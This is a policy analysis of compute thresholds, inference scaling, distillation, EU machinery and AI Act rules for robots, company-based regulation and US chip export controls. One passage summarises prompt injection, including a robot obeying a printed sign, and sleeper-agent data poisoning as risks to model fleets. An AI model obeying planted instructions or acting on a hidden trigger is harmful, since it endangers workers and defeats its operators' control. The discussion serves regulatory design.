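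In a broader measurement, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) plots many models' benchmark scores against the number of tokens they used. It groups the models by training compute and averages the ten best in each range of token use. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

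He describes this as a difference of about 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14. The difference in inference compute may be smaller still. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla rule, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have had about a third as many parameters, and each of their tokens would have taken about a third as many operations. Inference compute would then differ only about fivefold. Actual models depart from the rule, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that token counts overstate how much inference compute is needed to make up for less training.

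Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain viable, mainly because models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. He also found that scores level off for models from every period he examined, which he thinks somewhat weakens Ord's example of a 10²⁴ FLOP model that performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP one. He did this work as a fellow at MIRI, a research institute that proposes an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

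Ord and Ruiloba Portilla are closer on the exchange rate than that suggests. If matching each 10-fold increase in training compute takes 14 times as many tokens, matching a 1,000-fold increase would take about 3,000 times as many, which is less than Ord assumed. They disagree about whether a model can keep improving over that many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that current models can't, though on most of the benchmarks the number of tokens at which the score peaks has risen over time.

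He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token. Each trend line is based on only three settings per model, but the pattern is reassuring for thresholds because extra inference helped the small model least on hard tasks, which are regulators' main concern.

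Even when the gains from one technique level off, someone may find a better technique after the model's release. Goemans and colleagues cite a method in which a model repeatedly combines and improves a set of its own answers. With it, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI reasoning model, at its high setting. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion tokens, the largest training set in the Commission's worked examples, would take about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

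Tools also matter. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A good set-up can be cheap to build, and others can copy it once it is public. Goemans and colleagues also consider special data, such as a government's classified files, and cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have.

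### Abilities learned from a larger model

Distillation makes a small model more capable than its counted training compute suggests, even when nobody uses extra inference. The small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", using either text the teacher writes or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than the text because they also give the likelihood of each alternative. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Meta has since used a very large model, Behemoth, to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

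Here is how the EU's rules would treat a hypothetical case. A teacher model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. It generates 1 trillion tokens of private training text for a student model with 8 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in total.

| Compute | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10²⁶ | no |
| Writing the text | 4 × 10²³ | yes |
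| Training the student | 7.2 × 10²³ | yes |

The compute that legally counts toward the student model is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher model's training compute also counted, the student's total would be ten times the threshold.

If all of the teacher's compute counted, every student of a frontier model would cross the threshold, including one that had learned only to sort emails. A company that trains a student through a competitor's public service, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing, also has no way of knowing how much compute the teacher took. Excluding the teacher's compute is therefore defensible as a counting rule, but it makes a student's total weak evidence of what the student can do.

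The exclusion also applies when a company distils its own models one after another. If each generation is a new model that learns from the last, only the latest generation's training and data count. Ord's scenario of repeated improvement could work this way, with one model reasoning at length and its successor learning to reach the same answers directly. He also points out that the Act's oversight depends on a model reaching the EU market, so such a series could advance inside a company without outsiders knowing. A developer could deliberately use such rules to stay below a threshold, but companies can also create the same gap through ordinary engineering, because they want small models that are cheap to run.

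Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also note that a distilled model may be small enough to run on local hardware instead of in the cloud, where the provider might know who was using it. The regulator can then lose track of both where the ability came from and where it is being used.

### Three gaps

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, divides the problem into three parts.

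- **Threshold decoupling:** a model below the threshold can match frontier models when it uses more inference.
- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test at one inference budget may not describe the same model at a larger one.
- **Reasoning opacity:** outside auditors often can't see a model's chain of reasoning, and the visible text may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

The paper's example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of o1, a leading system at the time, after training on about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of the EU threshold. Inference may not be the cause, though, because R1 had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and better training methods can produce the same effect.

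The more practical problem is that evaluations go out of date. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cybersecurity agent built on a model below the threshold. Tested alone on a standard budget, the model scores below the level that would cause concern. But when it is connected to the web and a tool for running code, it can look up recently disclosed vulnerabilities, try an attack, read the error message and try again, which a test of single answers would not detect.

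The paper also suggests that such work can use far more compute for inference than the model's training did, but only over very many tasks. An agent that made 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each to Olmo 3 would use about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or three millionths of the compute used to pre-train the model. A single task can therefore be dangerous but use too little compute to stand out in anyone's compute records.

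### A filter or a measure of danger

Whether these gaps discredit thresholds depends on what a threshold is for. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) treat it as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A filter has to be easy to apply, catch most of the models that matter and exclude most of the rest, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what a model can do.

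Training compute is a practical basis for thresholds. According to a joint article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers, developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. A capability test can't be run until the model exists.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the opposing case. In Ansari's summary, she calls thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for what people do with a model after training. Ansari would keep thresholds to screen models but add rules for deployment.

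Hooker's point about instability is well supported. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 every year. At those rates, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take between about 5 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Meanwhile, chips have become cheaper and training budgets have grown, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. The threshold gradually covers too many models that are no longer near the frontier, and misses others that can do everything the models of 2023 could.

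Raising the compute threshold over time would solve only half of this problem. It would spare providers whose models are no longer remarkable, and it would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which moves with the most advanced models. That makes sense for a regulator worried about new and untested abilities. But a fixed ability, such as giving useful help to someone making a pathogen, is no less dangerous when better models appear, and the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. A regulator worried about that ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, until it covered too many models to work as a filter.

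The evidence on inference weakens Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as an initial filter less than it weakens the claim that training compute measures danger. Ruiloba Portilla finds that heavily trained models score higher at every inference budget, so a training-compute threshold can still help identify frontier models. But the models it flags need a good second test, and falling below the threshold doesn't show that a model is safe.

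### Proposed repairs

One proposal would put inference into the threshold itself. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Logarithms make sense because performance tends to improve by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. The paper calls the formula imperfect and gives no values for a and b, but Ord's exchange rate implies a range for b relative to a. If ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more training, b should be between about 0.5a and a. The table sets a to 1 and uses base-10 logarithms.

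| System | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per task | Score if b = 0.5 | Score if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short answer | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 33 | 40 |
| Smaller model, long search | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 33 | 42 |
| Tiny model, enormous search | 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ | 33 | 46 |

The ranking depends on a weight that nobody has measured well and that differs between tasks. The last row shows a more serious problem. A model trained with a thousandth of the EU's 10²³ indicator would do badly at hard problems however long it ran, but the formula's score keeps rising with running time, so this model scores at least as high as the others.

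It is also unclear which measure of inference the formula should use. Total inference only reflects how much people use a model, and inference per task would give the same model a different score for each customer. Although the formula expresses the trade-off well, it would make a bad legal test.

Ord considers a simpler change, a two-tier threshold. The rules would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, if their developers had trained them to use a lot of inference. He warns that this would make the rule less clear. It might also cover far more models than intended, because reasoning training is now common and even Olmo 3 is just above the lower threshold.

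Testing a model at several inference budgets is more promising. An evaluator would give the model the same dangerous tasks with, say, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million tokens and check whether its score was still rising at the largest budget. If it was, that budget was too small to show what the model can do. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call and test at that maximum. He would also require logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. These logs would help only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

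A maximum per call is the wrong limit, however, because a user can make thousands of calls and combine the results. Goemans and colleagues describe a better standard, based on what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For example, at $2 an hour, $10,000 would rent an H100 for 5,000 hours. Even at 3 percent of the chip's peak speed, Olmo 3 could generate about 8 billion tokens in that time, roughly 5,000 times as many as the smaller models needed in the GPQA comparison. An evaluator could afford that for a few important scenarios. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly $22 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed, so a $10,000 test would add less than a thousandth to that cost. Experts' time and the search for good tools would probably cost more than renting the chips.

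Such a test would still cover only the methods known when the evaluators ran it. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that these rules govern, accept that developers may not be able to foresee everything users will later achieve. They recommend monitoring models after release and supplementing rules for individual models rather than replacing them. A company that runs a model through its own service can repeat its tests and cap how much inference each customer uses. Once the model's parameters are public, the company can do neither for other people's copies.

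EU rules already leave some room to look beyond training compute. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess the most advanced models. He thinks the EU could also rely more on capability tests to decide which models to cover, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas SB 53 would not allow such a designation.

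A provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission and test the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but nobody has to run the tests that would show whether it should, so the Commission or its scientific panel would first have to suspect that particular model. Testing a sample of the strongest models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, at budgets a determined user could afford, would show how many dangerous abilities the current threshold misses.

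## Which rules fit inexpensive models built into products?

Training-compute thresholds have gaps, but lowering them to cover the small models in robots, vehicles and factory equipment would be a mistake for most products, because the danger from a machine depends on its task and surroundings. A robot arm that moves boxes inside a locked cage is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same arm running the same model can break a worker's wrist if its job is to hand her tools.

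Product-safety law already makes this distinction. It is less effective against faults that affect many machines at once, which gives regulators a reason to pay some attention to the models too.

### What a lower threshold would cover

Training a chemical plant controller with 1 million parameters on 10 billion sets of sensor readings, about four months' worth at a thousand a second, would take 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is more than 150 million times higher. At the prices Denain and Wu assumed, the training would cost about 13 cents. Training a robot model with 450 million parameters on 100 billion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about $600.

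A threshold low enough to cover the robot model would therefore cover any model a student with $600 chose to train. It would include thousands of harmless models, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from it about which ones control dangerous machines. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that governments have few people with the technical knowledge to enforce AI rules. A very broad rule would leave them less time for each model.

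Ranking machines by compute also puts them in the wrong order of danger. A controller of this size needs about 1/15,000 as much computing to run as the robot in the earlier illustration, but its mistakes could release toxic gas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, instead uses criteria based on physical danger, none of which concerns computing. When the European Commission considers stricter checks for a category of machine, it must weigh how badly the machine could injure someone, how many people it could affect, how often they face the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

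Rules based on use can also be too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. Machinery law has less of this problem because a crushing hazard is easier to define than a consequential decision.

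### One fault in a million machines

The best argument for looking beyond the individual machine is that copies of a model can fail together. Suppose each of a million robots has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous failure each day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and the chance of more than ten in a day is about 1 in 100 million. Now suppose the robots share a model, and each day there is a one-in-a-million chance that a bad update makes all of them fail. The fleet still averages one failure a day, but when one robot fails, the other 999,999 fail on the same day.

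A risk assessment of a single robot would give the same answer in both cases.

The cause could be an ordinary mistake or an attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a "sleeper agent" attack, the attacker plants training data that makes the model misbehave when something later triggers it. They point out that either could do great harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. They write about frontier systems with hundreds of millions of users, but the argument also applies to small models in large fleets. For example, a robot that can read text in its camera images might follow an instruction on a printed sign.

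Fleets from different makers can also fail together. If ten robot makers fine-tune the same open-weight model, all ten products may inherit its faults, and each maker might not know that the others were affected.

The risk of a shared fault is a reason to monitor software versions and fleet sizes. It gives little support to counting FLOP, because a million chemical controllers could share a fault just as a million robots could, while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The obvious precaution, sending each update to a small part of the fleet first, also has nothing to do with compute. Suppose an update makes robots that work around the clock drop a load once in every 10,000 hours. Ten test robots running for a week would have only about a 15 percent chance of revealing the fault. If the maker sent the update to 1 percent of a million robots, it could expect 24 dropped loads on the first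 day, enough to notice the problem and stop, compared with 2,400 if it updated the whole fleet at once.

### A factory robot sold in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a German company starts selling a wheeled robot with one arm that carries parts around a factory and loads them into machines. A planning model with 4 billion parameters controls the arm, and a much smaller camera model stops the robot when someone comes too close. The company made the planning model by fine-tuning another firm's open-weight model.

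The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Before selling the robot, the maker has to assess its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse and from anything the maker intends the robot to learn later. It must then document the design, complete a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules. Several of the technical requirements bear directly on AI:

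- The control system must withstand foreseeable attacks as well as ordinary faults.
- A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a robot whose model runs on a server needs a safe way to stop without it.
- The robot must be able to report which software it needs to operate safely.
- It must log each new version of its safety software and keep the record for five years.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for a human supervisor who receives alerts and can stop or restart the machine, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*. CEMA represents Europe's farm machinery makers, who face the same rule.

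Stricter requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If they operate with some autonomy, they must stay within a defined task and space, record data about their safety decisions, and keep it for a year. An outside body must assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function, one of six categories that require such assessment according to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation. In the example, the camera model would need outside assessment but the planning model probably would not, because only the camera model is meant to protect people.

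The regulation does not define "self-evolving", however. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. The maker could argue that a model with fixed parameters does not evolve, even if a new version replaces it every month. On that reading, the rules that legislators wrote with machine learning in mind would not cover the most common way of deploying a neural network.

Updates raise a similar difficulty. The regulation's definition of "substantial modification" includes digital changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan them and they require new protective measures. If a factory retrained the robot for a different job, the change might qualify, but the manufacturer's own monthly update would not, even if it went to every robot on the same night.

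If an update introduces a danger, the maker must correct, withdraw or recall the robots and immediately inform the national authorities. An authority can also order a recall of a machine that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, and the maker must then take corrective action on all the affected machines it has sold in the EU. This power applies to a particular product, so it would not automatically cover another maker's robots that ran the same faulty model. But the authority must tell the Commission and other EU countries about the product's supply chain, which may be enough for someone to notice that other robots use the same model.

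### How the Omnibus divides machinery between two laws

Under the EU's original plan, this robot would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation if it were sold in late 2027. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI include risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and they were due to apply to AI in products from 2 August 2027.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, chiefly the one that classifies systems as high-risk and one on testing in real conditions. The Commission must instead write the main technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation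 2023/1230* (2026) explains the practical benefit, which is that a manufacturer should not need one assessment for the AI component and another for the whole machine. (EUROGIP is a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe.)

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A |
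| by 2 August 2028 | new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The robot sold in March 2027 therefore has to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems. If the factory also used the robot's cameras to evaluate workers, that use would probably fall under the December 2027 duties. For up to 18 months, the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements will be the main protection against the robot's AI failing. Harmonised standards are technical documents that show manufacturers how to comply. According to EUROGIP, none yet existed for AI in machinery in August 2026. Until they do, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

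It is unclear whether the new requirements will cover robots already on sale. Under the AI Act, a maker that has sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. If the Commission copied this exemption, the robot in the example could stay on sale for years under the 2027 rules. Much would then depend on whether retraining the model counted as a significant change.

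The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because legislators thought the old one made too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the Omnibus's preamble, AI that only automates a task or improves performance does not have a safety function. That seems to exclude the planning model, but its failure could swing the arm into someone. Its classification probably depends on whether the camera model and the emergency stop would reliably prevent the injury. The maker therefore has a good reason to keep the safety system separate from the planning model.

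The Machinery Regulation excludes cars because they have their own law. Under that law, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas most machinery makers can assess their own products. Vehicle law also regulates updates more closely. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates and to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they may need a further approval. A similar rule for robots would handle the monthly update better than the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification does, but it would cost small manufacturers more.

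### What the upstream provider owes

The robot's planning model began as another company's product. Suppose that company trained its 4-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the original model can generate text, it is probably a general-purpose model, but its training compute is about a fortieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Its provider therefore has only the AI Act's basic duties. For most open-source models, the Act waives the basic duty to document the model for business customers.

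Fine-tuning the model on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings takes another 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 1 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third that would make the robot maker a provider of a general-purpose model. So neither company has to carry out the safety tests that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. The robot maker must still make the robot safe, but it relies on a model that it did not train and may not fully understand. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue, about use-based rules, that a company using a model can seldom detect dangerous properties that arose during its training.

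The coming AI requirements may not help much with this. The European Union's list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over includes quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It leaves out the articles on responsibilities along the supply chain and on the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. National law can cover part of what is missing on users' duties, since EU countries may set their own rules to protect workers who use machinery. On the supply chain, a robot maker that buys a model can ask for fault warnings in its contract, but one that downloads an open-weight model has only a licence.

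### Regulating the company instead of the model

Upstream developers could instead face duties based on the kind of company they are, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for frontier AI. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties could range from regular disclosures to inspections as strict as those for nuclear plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which to choose.

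Some writers compare AI developers to banks, which governments often regulate as institutions because a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's later actions don't usually make pills that have already left the factory more dangerous. A robot that receives monthly updates is more like the bank's product in this respect.

Company-based rules also avoid several problems with training-compute thresholds. Nobody has to decide whether failed runs count or when a modified model becomes a new one. The regulator can ask about dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as poor protection of research secrets or an employee who sabotages the safety tests. A company that runs dozens of small models together doesn't escape the rules just because each model is below a threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind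 also suggest regulating organisations, or the riskiest applications, to depend less on measurements of compute.

Some US state laws, such as Illinois's SB 315, use a company's revenue as a test. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that both have trained a model above its compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a revenue test can miss a well-funded company that does not yet sell much. The table compares the tests for five hypothetical companies.

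| Company | $1 billion R&D test | SB 53's heavier duties | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with large sales | yes | yes | no |
| Start-up that spends $2 billion on a frontier model but has few customers | yes | no | no |
| Maker of the factory robot | no | no | yes |
| Small developer of the robot's open-weight model | no | no | no |
| Factory that buys the robot | no | no | no |

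The small open-weight developer falls outside all three, although a fault in its model could reach every robot that runs it. For example, MiniMax and Z.ai both publish models that anyone can build into a product, and judging by their 2025 spending on R&D compute, both would probably have been below the $1 billion line.

A robotics company can also spend heavily without qualifying. Figure plans to spend $3.5 billion on compute, possibly more than $1 billion in some years, but the sample law counts only spending on research into models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. It is unclear whether a model that moves a robot's hands would count as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they are not trying to regulate narrow systems.

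One objection to the proposal is that companies might split their research among subsidiaries to stay below the proposed threshold. The paper convincingly replies that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such splitting would be easy to spot.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they suggest a second company-based regime if the number of firms is manageable, and otherwise investment in defences such as more resilient infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds to the concern by attributing the concentration of frontier AI partly to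 the scarce chips and energy that large pre-training runs need. If developers come to need less of these, there may be more companies to regulate, and they may be harder to find.

A proposal in Lawfare would place all frontier developers under a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it. According to the proposal, a supervising agency and careful governance rules can guard against both. Like the spending test, the proposal would leave out the robot maker and the small model developer.

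Company-based rules work best when the company that develops a model also runs it, because one firm can then test the model, watch how people use it and fix it. Ansari points out that often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it. He cites Williams and colleagues, who favour voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers before governments regulate the companies that adapt models.

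The most useful upstream duty for the factory robot would be a narrow one, requiring a model's provider to warn product makers when it learns of a dangerous fault. If the model is open-weight and the provider doesn't know who uses it, the provider would have to publish the warning. Makers would have to record which upstream model each product contains and check for warnings. This would be a small addition, because the Machinery Regulation already requires the robot to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it would work for a 13-cent controller as well as for a frontier model.

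## How do export controls treat chips that run models?

US export controls apply to a chip before its buyer decides whether to use it for training models or running them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, classifies AI chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, so a chip can score low on this measure and still run models well. Nvidia designed such a chip, the H20, for the Chinese market.

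The controls have always been aimed at running AI models as well as training them. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) justifies them on the grounds that China wants to use advanced chips to develop and deploy AI, with the goal of surpassing US military capabilities.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance:

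TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it performs a second, multiplied by their bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires exporters to use the highest TPP if a chip has different values at different bit lengths. They must calculate it from the peak rate that the manufacturer advertises for dense arithmetic. Many chips also have a "sparse" rate, often twice as high, which assumes that the model lets the chip skip some multiplications.

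The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It is used to control small, fast chips that a buyer could combine into a large system. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 6.4, which puts it in the same category as a chip three times as fast.

The two categories date from October 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced an earlier set of limits. Selling chips in either category to China requires a licence.

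| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Neither category takes account of memory. A separate one, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. It applies to memory sold separately, which Chinese companies need for their own chips, but not to memory already packaged with a processor. Memory is covered if it moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. A stack of 100 square millimetres would therefore be exempt only at or below 200 gigabytes per second, and a designer would need 20 such stacks to match the H20's memory bandwidth.

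The controls are looser for chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. If such a chip has a TPP below 4,800, neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b covers it. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, 3A090.a covers it, but the exporter may qualify for a licence exception.

Classification therefore depends partly on how a company advertises its product. *A Growing Yard*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, checked more than 900 AI chips against the three criteria and found that the rules can also cover general-purpose processors, regardless of what BIS intended.

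### The H100 and the H20 compared

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to fall below the limits. Nvidia's figure for that chip is 296 trillion operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line. The H20 is also under the separate density limit of 3.2. Its silicon is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

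The table compares arithmetic with memory. The H200 is a version of the H100 with faster memory, and the MI325X is a competing chip from AMD. The figures for both come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Bandwidth per 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 210 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 1,690 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 300 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | 290 |

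The H20 is a poor chip for training. Olmo 3's main pre-training run took about 44 days on up to 1,024 H100s. The same number of H20s, working at the same fraction of their peak speed, would have taken about 300 days.

To run Olmo for one user, a chip has to read 64 gigabytes of parameters for each token. An H100 can therefore generate at most 52 tokens a second and an H20 about 63, so the H20 is 20 percent faster even though it looks like the cheaper chip.

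The H20's advantage disappears as more users are batched together. At 16-bit precision, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 45, and with several hundred users could in theory generate nearly seven times as many tokens. Long conversations make batching less effective, which helps the H20 relative to the H100. The H20 also has more memory to hold users' stored text (96 gigabytes against 80).

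The H20 is also slow at reading new prompts. At peak speed it would need about 3.5 seconds to process 8,000 tokens with Olmo, compared with half a second for the H100. The H20 is therefore better suited to agents that mostly reuse cached text than to a service that summarises new documents.

Companies could still train models on H20s despite the chip's weak arithmetic. A buyer who can afford the chips, the power and the network to connect them can match the arithmetic speed of 1,024 H100s with about 6,850 H20s. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a policy group's claim in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely broke a separate US rule on supercomputers.

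### A robot's computer under the same test

The Jetson Thor has a TPP of about 4,140. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, but that rate assumes sparsity. The rule counts only the dense rate, which is half as high, and multiplies it by 4. The 8-bit rate of 517 trillion gives nearly the same TPP. Using the advertised rate would give a TPP of 8,280, well above the limit.

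The Thor falls outside both categories because its total processing performance is below 4,800 and Nvidia sells it for robots. If Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres, it would probably fall in the stricter category, because its performance density is at least 5.92 unless its logic circuits cover more than about 700 square millimetres. That area would make the chip nearly as large as an H100.

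This lenient treatment barely weakens the controls on data-centre chips. A buyer would need four Thors to match an H100's TPP and 12 to match its memory bandwidth, and would then have to connect them. But it means the controls barely restrict edge deployment. Tesla's 2019 driver-assistance computer has a TPP of 1,152 even if all its processors count as a single chip. A country could put AI into millions of cars and robots without buying anything covered by 3A090.a or 3A090.b, although US rules on military buyers and blacklisted companies would still apply.

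Export controls may cover future robot computers. The larger version of the IGX Thor, Nvidia's industrial computer, has a separate graphics card. The advertised total suggests that the card alone has a TPP of about 7,000, assuming that the total also includes sparsity. That would put the card in 3A090.a, so a factory in China could get one only with a licence or under one of the exceptions.

### From the H20 to the H200

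On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The government had therefore begun to control the bandwidth that made the H20 good at inference, but it did so by instructing particular companies and left the published thresholds in 3A090 unchanged.

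NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, about 12 percent of its data-centre revenue. It also reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase orders it no longer expected to use.

The government reversed course within months. In July 2025, as part of a truce in the trade war with China, it signalled that it might allow H20 sales (Fortune, 2025). In December, President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the terms, the US government would receive 25 percent (JD Supra).

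The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, BIS considers applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary kind of working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for such chips. The H200 and the MI325X qualify for case-by-case review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, at roughly 40,000.

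The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports to China do not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Total exports of the model to China, measured in TPP, are at most half of what US customers have received.
- An independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment.
- The buyer is not a military user, and screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

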